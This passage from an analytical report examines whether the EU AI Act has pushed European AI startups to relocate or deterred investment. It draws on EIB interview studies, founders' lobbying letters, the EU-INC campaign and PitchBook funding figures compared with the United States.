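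Much of this movement is older than the AI Act. The unicorn figure ends in the year the Commission proposed the law, and in 2017 Mind the Bridge's *European Dual Companies* already estimated that 14% of European scaleups had moved their headquarters abroad while keeping a strong presence at home. Any effect of the Act would have to appear as an increase over such earlier rates, measured in the same way. Founders would produce an increase if they acted on their stated intentions. If the Dutch founders follow through on their plans, more than a third of recently funded Dutch startups will leave within two years, roughly ten times the share of European venture-backed startups that the Joint Research Centre found had moved at all.

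### The European Investment Bank's interviews

The EIB, working with the Commission, hired the consultancy EY to study why companies moved. EY contacted 440 companies and interviewed 91, of which 71 were suitable for the analysis. The study's executive summary wrongly gives 440 as the number interviewed, so accounts that rely on it may overstate the sample. Of the 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to the UK, and one each to Dubai, Singapore and New Zealand.

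The EIB defines relocation as setting up a holding company outside the EU or moving headquarters or core operations there, so a flip counts as relocation. The 71 also include companies that never moved because EU residents founded them abroad. Every company had relocated only in part. Typically, a company created an American parent, hired a sales team in the United States and kept its engineers in Europe. Some of the American entities were little more than shells that made the business look American to investors and clients.

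Access to markets and funding was the main motive. The most important immediate trigger was American investors' preference for American companies, ideally ones registered in Delaware. In 11 cases, investors explicitly asked for the move. Other founders moved because they knew investors preferred it or because they expected to be asked in a later funding round.

In the study's section on regulation, the EIB reports that many people in the startup world see the AI Act as a barrier that slows experimentation and adds compliance work when a company most needs speed. The EIB does not say how many interviewees held this view, or identify any company that left because of the Act. It set out to study moves made between 2010 and 2024, so the Act could have influenced few of them, and mostly because companies anticipated it. Founders also complained about conflicting national rules, monthly tax filings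 in Germany, the GDPR and the need for a notary to issue shares. The study discusses labour law at much greater length than AI rules.

The EIB also describes restrictive regulation as a main reason startups are now looking to the Middle East. This may be true of founders who are still deciding, but only one of the 71 companies had moved there.

The EIB says its sample is not representative. EY started from a list of companies that already had their headquarters outside the EU, then added names from sources that included Y Combinator, an American startup accelerator. Y Combinator invests only in companies based in the United States or a few other places, so European startups often need a foreign parent company to join. Including these startups probably made investor demands look more common than they are among all companies that move.

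Interviewing mainly companies that left also makes it impossible to tell which of their complaints caused the move. If nine in ten of them dislike the AI Act, but so do nine in ten of those that stayed, that dislike does not explain which companies leave. Atomico's survey, which included both groups, found that funding was the main driver for a larger share of the founders who considered moving but stayed than of those who moved.

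Companies that moved and then failed are harder to find and interview, which may be one reason the founders the EIB interviewed mostly judged their move a success. The interviews also miss startups that stayed in Europe and dropped a high-risk product. Weik, Achleitner and Braun could identify foreign venture capital as a predictor of relocation because their data included companies that stayed. Testing the AI Act's effect in the same way would require comparing startups with high-risk products to similar startups without them, before and after the Act.

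## What founders and investors argue in public, and where investment has gone

Critics of the AI Act have made their public case mainly in open letters and interviews. Their argument about funding is roughly that a startup unsure whether its product is high-risk pays lawyers to find out, and investors' lawyers check the answer during due diligence, the examination of a company before a deal. Spending on this and on compliance makes the startup's money run out sooner. Investors respond, they say, by offering a lower valuation, choosing companies with low-risk products or asking for an American parent company. European AI funding has nevertheless grown quickly since 2023, though this doesn't show whether the Act has held some of it back.

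### How compliance could lower a valuation

A startup that spends a €2 million seed round evenly over two years has about €83,000 a month. By the 2021 estimates, complying with the AI Act would cost a company without a quality management system (QMS) €264,000 to €401,000 in the first year, or three to five months of that budget. If the startup raised €2.4 million to cover this, at a valuation of €8 million before the round, the founders would sell 23% of the company instead of 20%.

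Most startups could survive that. Uncertainty may do more damage, because an investor who doesn't know whether a company will need €400,000 or nothing can back a different company. Nine of the 15 investors in appliedAI's 2022 survey said they would focus on low-risk AI. Having an American parent company wouldn't remove that uncertainty for products sold in the EU.

Companies that build products on other firms' models complain mostly about this uncertainty. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French maker of e-commerce software, said his company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He objected that a company which substantially modifies an AI system becomes its provider, yet nobody could tell him what counted as a substantial modification. He also expected regulators in 27 countries to interpret the Act differently.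 The interview-based white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that smaller firms also struggle to work out which rules apply to a particular use.

The argument that compliance costs shrink a seed round hardly applies to companies that train their own models. Aleph Alpha, a German model developer, had raised more than $500 million by January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). Even a €5 million compliance bill would take about 1% of that. Model developers have argued instead that the GPAI rules would expose them to liability and put them at a disadvantage against American rivals.

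### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

In June 2023, more than 150 executives signed the open letter *Artificial Intelligence*, two weeks after the European Parliament voted to regulate foundation models, large models that others build applications on. They warned that innovative companies could move abroad and that investors could withdraw capital from European AI. They wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body. They accepted safety testing before release and labels on AI-generated content.

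The letter gives no cost estimate and names no company that planned to leave. Its signatories had different interests. All three founders of the French model developer Mistral AI signed, as did Atomico's chief executive and partners at the venture firms Elaia, Ventech and OneRagtime. These founders and investors would all gain from lighter rules for the companies they own. Many other signatories ran large established businesses, such as Siemens and Carrefour. Andreas Liebl signed as appliedAI's chief executive half a year after co-leading its survey, so he was campaigning on the question the survey had set out to measure.

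Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, expected startups to suffer more than large companies with "an armada of lawyers" (Shin, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, 2023). But startups don't all want the same rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He also compared models to programming languages and said that application developers should be responsible for safety (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023).

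That would have helped Mistral but raised costs for its customers. A startup that sells a hiring tool has to document how the tool works, which is difficult if the supplier of the underlying model owes it no information. *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, an article by the Brussels think tank CFG, claims that more than 45,000 small digital companies supported including foundation models in the Act. That number is probably an association's membership rather than a count of companies that each took a position. Still, it is evidence that not all small-business associations sided with the model developers.

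Aleph Alpha was more willing than Mistral to accept duties on models. In October 2023 it joined an industry federation and two other startups in signing a statement, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories rejected a threshold based on computing power, arguing that the computation used in training does not determine a model's risk. They proposed instead that all developers document their models and attack them to find weaknesses. Developers who published their models and risk documentation would have no further duties. Closed models would also need outside testing before sale and independent audits afterwards. The proposal was serious, but it would have placed the heaviest duties on closed competitors such as OpenAI.

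In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly turned against binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies, Aleph Alpha and Mistral in particular. The three governments' joint position, quoted by the German AI Association (2023), called for "mandatory self-regulation". The compromise of 8 December kept binding duties, including the computing threshold that Aleph Alpha had rejected.

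Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the result of the AI Act negotiations and promised to implement it in an exemplary way, while warning that undefined legal terms could hurt smaller providers. A month later, its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", but still expected hefty compliance costs (Clark, 2024, *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*).

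### The campaign to "stop the clock"

More letters came in mid-2025, shortly before the GPAI duties began to apply. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, wrote the first and gathered close to 30 supporters within days, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The supporters included a founder of the app-building service Lovable, executives of the AI companies Synthesia and Legora, and the investors Harry Stebbings of 20VC and Judith Dada of Visionaries Club. The letter asked for a "well-calibrated pause".

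Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company Elfcare, said in an interview about the letter that startups might move elsewhere, or investors might start avoiding European companies "because of the extra risk". She gave no example of an investor who had done so.

On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative published a larger letter with a more precise demand. Its signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk and GPAI duties, because the standards and guidelines that companies needed were late. The letter had 49 signatories at first, according to DIGIT, and now has 58. They include Mensch, the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, and a co-founder of the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The letter does not mention relocation or give a figure for compliance costs.

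The American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the initiative and, as an investor in technology companies, would benefit from the delay. The signatories also have commercial ties to one another. TotalEnergies, BNP Paribas and the chip-equipment maker ASML, whose chief executives all signed, are customers of Mistral, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

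Mistral both backed the delay and signed the GPAI code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The code appeared on 10 July, a week after the letter, and Kroet (2025) lists Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first 26 signatories on 1 August. Black Forest Labs also did both, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists it as a signatory. These positions are compatible because the letter's backers had complained that the code was still missing, and once the EU refused to postpone the GPAI duties, signing was a relatively cheap way to meet them. Signing does suggest that none of the three companies considered the GPAI rules impossible to follow.

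Mensch's own views are milder than the letter. In March 2025 he described European AI regulation as "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025). He was more worried about market fragmentation and about whether European companies were ambitious enough in adopting AI. In an undated policy paper, Mistral AI asks the EU to publish standards before the rules that depend on them take effect, and to define systemic-risk thresholds more clearly. About 75% of Mistral's sales are in Europe, so it would keep most of its duties under the Act even if it relocated.

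ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports that the Commission rejected the pause in July 2025. The EU postponed the high-risk duties a year later, which gave companies that build high-risk products much of what the letter asked for. The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on time, so model developers got no delay.

Companies kept lobbying despite the prospect of a deferral. Shortly before negotiations on it resumed in May 2026, Mensch and six chief executives of older companies, including SAP, Siemens and ASML, called for "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements", according to The Stack. Experts and rights groups opposed to the changes wrote in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* that the changes went far beyond the technical adjustments the Commission had described, and that the Commission had not followed basic democratic procedures.

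### Investors and founders who disagree

Pär-Jörgen Pärson, a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone, denies that regulation is the main obstacle. He thinks European startups depend too heavily on American cloud services, app stores and late-stage investors. In *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*, Pärson (2026) writes that early-stage AI funding is about equal in Europe and the United States, but that later-stage funding in Europe is one-sixth of the American level. American investors lead 73% of European AI companies' later growth rounds. That fits the relocation studies, which linked moves abroad to American investors.

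Pärson accepts some complaints about regulation. He argues that large technology companies used compliance teams to get past the GDPR while European publishers struggled. He also wants the EU to force the large platforms to open up to competitors, and he discloses in his article that Northzone owns stakes in companies that could benefit. Daniel Keiper-Knorr of the venture firm Speedinvest likewise ranked capital markets above lighter rules, telling The Stack that no public programme could achieve as much as one united European market for shares.

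Some founders expect the Act to help them sell. In *The EU AI Act isn’t a buzz-kill, it’s a stress test*, Jenkinson (2026) predicts that the market will favour companies that build in transparency and safety controls from the start. Paul Jenkinson runs the AI company Whitespace and writes from experience in defence and government, where customers already demand human oversight. His prediction may well be true for a company with cautious public customers, because its competitors would now have to meet similar requirements. It is less convincing for a small startup whose customers want a cheap product quickly, and he offers no sales figures.

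Regulation also creates business for startups that help others comply. Reversa, for example, raised €750,000 in November 2026 to automate regulatory processes with AI agents, according to Tech.eu. But what its customers pay is part of the compliance cost that other founders complain about.

A newer argument is that European law is at least predictable. In June 2026, American restrictions cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for some weeks, disrupting European businesses and governments. Austria then reportedly urged the EU to attract Anthropic, presenting legal stability as an advantage. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026), who advises companies on innovation strategy, doubts that this would be enough, because the United States has about three quarters of the world's frontier AI computing capacity and a company that moved would still depend on it.

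The episode was the opposite of what Weber had said a year earlier he feared, that EU rules would make European companies lose access to American models. However, the EU's own rules have been less stable than the argument suggests. The EU postponed the high-risk duties late, which penalised companies that had already spent money preparing for them.

### The campaign for a single European company form

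Founders have also campaigned for EU-INC, a company form that would be the same in every member state. It could reduce the need for startups to move their parent companies abroad by giving investors one set of European rules instead of 27. More than 26,000 founders, investors and others backed the campaign before the Commission presented its proposal on 18 March 2026, according to Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026). Signing a petition takes less effort than drafting a letter, so this number can't be compared directly with the few dozen signatures on the AI Act letters. The campaign does show that complaints about Europe extend well beyond AI rules.

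The dispute is over how uniform the new company form would be. In *The 28th Regime must be a Regulation* (Allied for Startups, October 2025), startup associations insisted that the EU pass a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each country turns into its own law. But the ETUC (2026), Europe's trade union confederation, cites the Council's lawyers as saying that the EU's company laws have all rested on a different treaty article from the one such a regulation would need. The lawyers saw a significant risk that the EU's top court would annul the law. In June, the unions asked for the proposal to be withdrawn.

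In September, leading founders and investors warned that the EU-Inc proposal could result in "a legal structure so diluted that nobody uses it". IO+'s *European startups reject watered-down EU-Inc proposal* (2026) reports that startup organisations called on the Commission to withdraw the text at the Slush conference in Helsinki on 19 November, saying it was no longer a viable alternative. The founders who signed would gain from cheaper fundraising and simpler expansion, and their investors from easier deals. These changes would not affect a company's duties under the AI Act.

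### Where investment has gone

Funding for European AI has risen, which would be unexpected if the Act were driving investors out altogether. Pärson reports a record $21.8 billion in 2025, up 58% in a year. The data firm PitchBook counts differently and finds slower growth. Its *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) shows European AI investment rising 34% to €24.8 billion, only 8% above 2022. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for €13.4 billion of the €21.9 billion in European venture deal value, or 61.3%. Tech.eu reports that Atomico puts 2026 investment in European startups of all kinds at $81 billion.

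These totals rule out a collapse in funding but can't show that the Act is harmless. AI investment has surged worldwide, so European funding could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the Act. Investors also had little reason yet to factor in the full cost of high-risk duties that haven't begun.

Ten of about 2,800 deals made up 39% of European venture investment in the first quarter. Nine of the ten went to AI companies, and about half of the money in those nine went to companies in Britain, which is outside the EU. The largest recipient, Nscale, provides cloud computing, which the high-risk rules hardly affect. PitchBook lists more than €1 billion for the German company Cloover, but only €22 million of that was equity and the rest was debt.

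Such totals would not show a four-person startup's failure to raise €1 million. The number of European venture deals in all sectors fell from 15,459 in 2021 to 10,431 in 2025, so fewer startups are getting money even as the largest get more. Higher interest rates could explain much of that, and the figures do not separate AI startups with high-risk products from the rest. Signing a letter against the Act evidently didn't deter investors from backing the most successful companies. Legora raised €467 million in March 2026, and Parloa, a German company whose co-founder had signed the July 2025 letter, raised €299 million in January.

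A comparison with the United States looks worse for Europe. The table uses PitchBook's figures, in which "Europe" includes the UK and Israel.

| Year | AI investment in Europe | AI investment in the US | Europe as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €22.0 billion | €96.6 billion | 23% |
| 2022 | €23.0 billion | €71.6 billion | 32% |
| 2023 | €15.2 billion | €63.8 billion | 24% |
| 2024 | €18.5 billion | €102.9 billion | 18% |
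| 2025 | €24.8 billion | €180.5 billion | 14% |
| 2026, to 20 March | €12.7 billion | €181.5 billion | 7% |

Europe has lost ground since 2022, as critics of the Act would predict, but much of the gap is probably due to the enormous sums investors began putting into a few American model developers in the same period. Few European companies could have absorbed such sums, with or without the Act.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used a more careful version of this comparison to study the GDPR. They compared technology venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. If deals in both places had been following similar trends, a new gap between them could be attributed to the law. In the 2018 version of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, they estimated that the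 number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%.

An EU technology law does appear to have reduced venture funding, at least briefly, which is a reason to take the investors' warnings seriously. However, the method measures the change in European deals relative to American ones. If European deals stayed at 100 while American deals rose from 100 to 110 for unrelated reasons, it would record a fall of about 9%. A deal that investors moved from Europe to the United States would also count twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States.

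The GDPR also differs from the AI Act in ways that matter for funding. It applied on a single day to nearly every company handling personal data, whereas the AI Act is narrower and arrives in stages. Investors could have reacted to the proposal in 2021, the final law in 2024 or the postponement in 2026. Comparing EU startups with British ones could understate the Act's effect, because many British startups sell in the EU and must follow the Act there. The UK may still be a better comparison than the United States in some ways, since it is closer to the EU and has no AI boom of American size.
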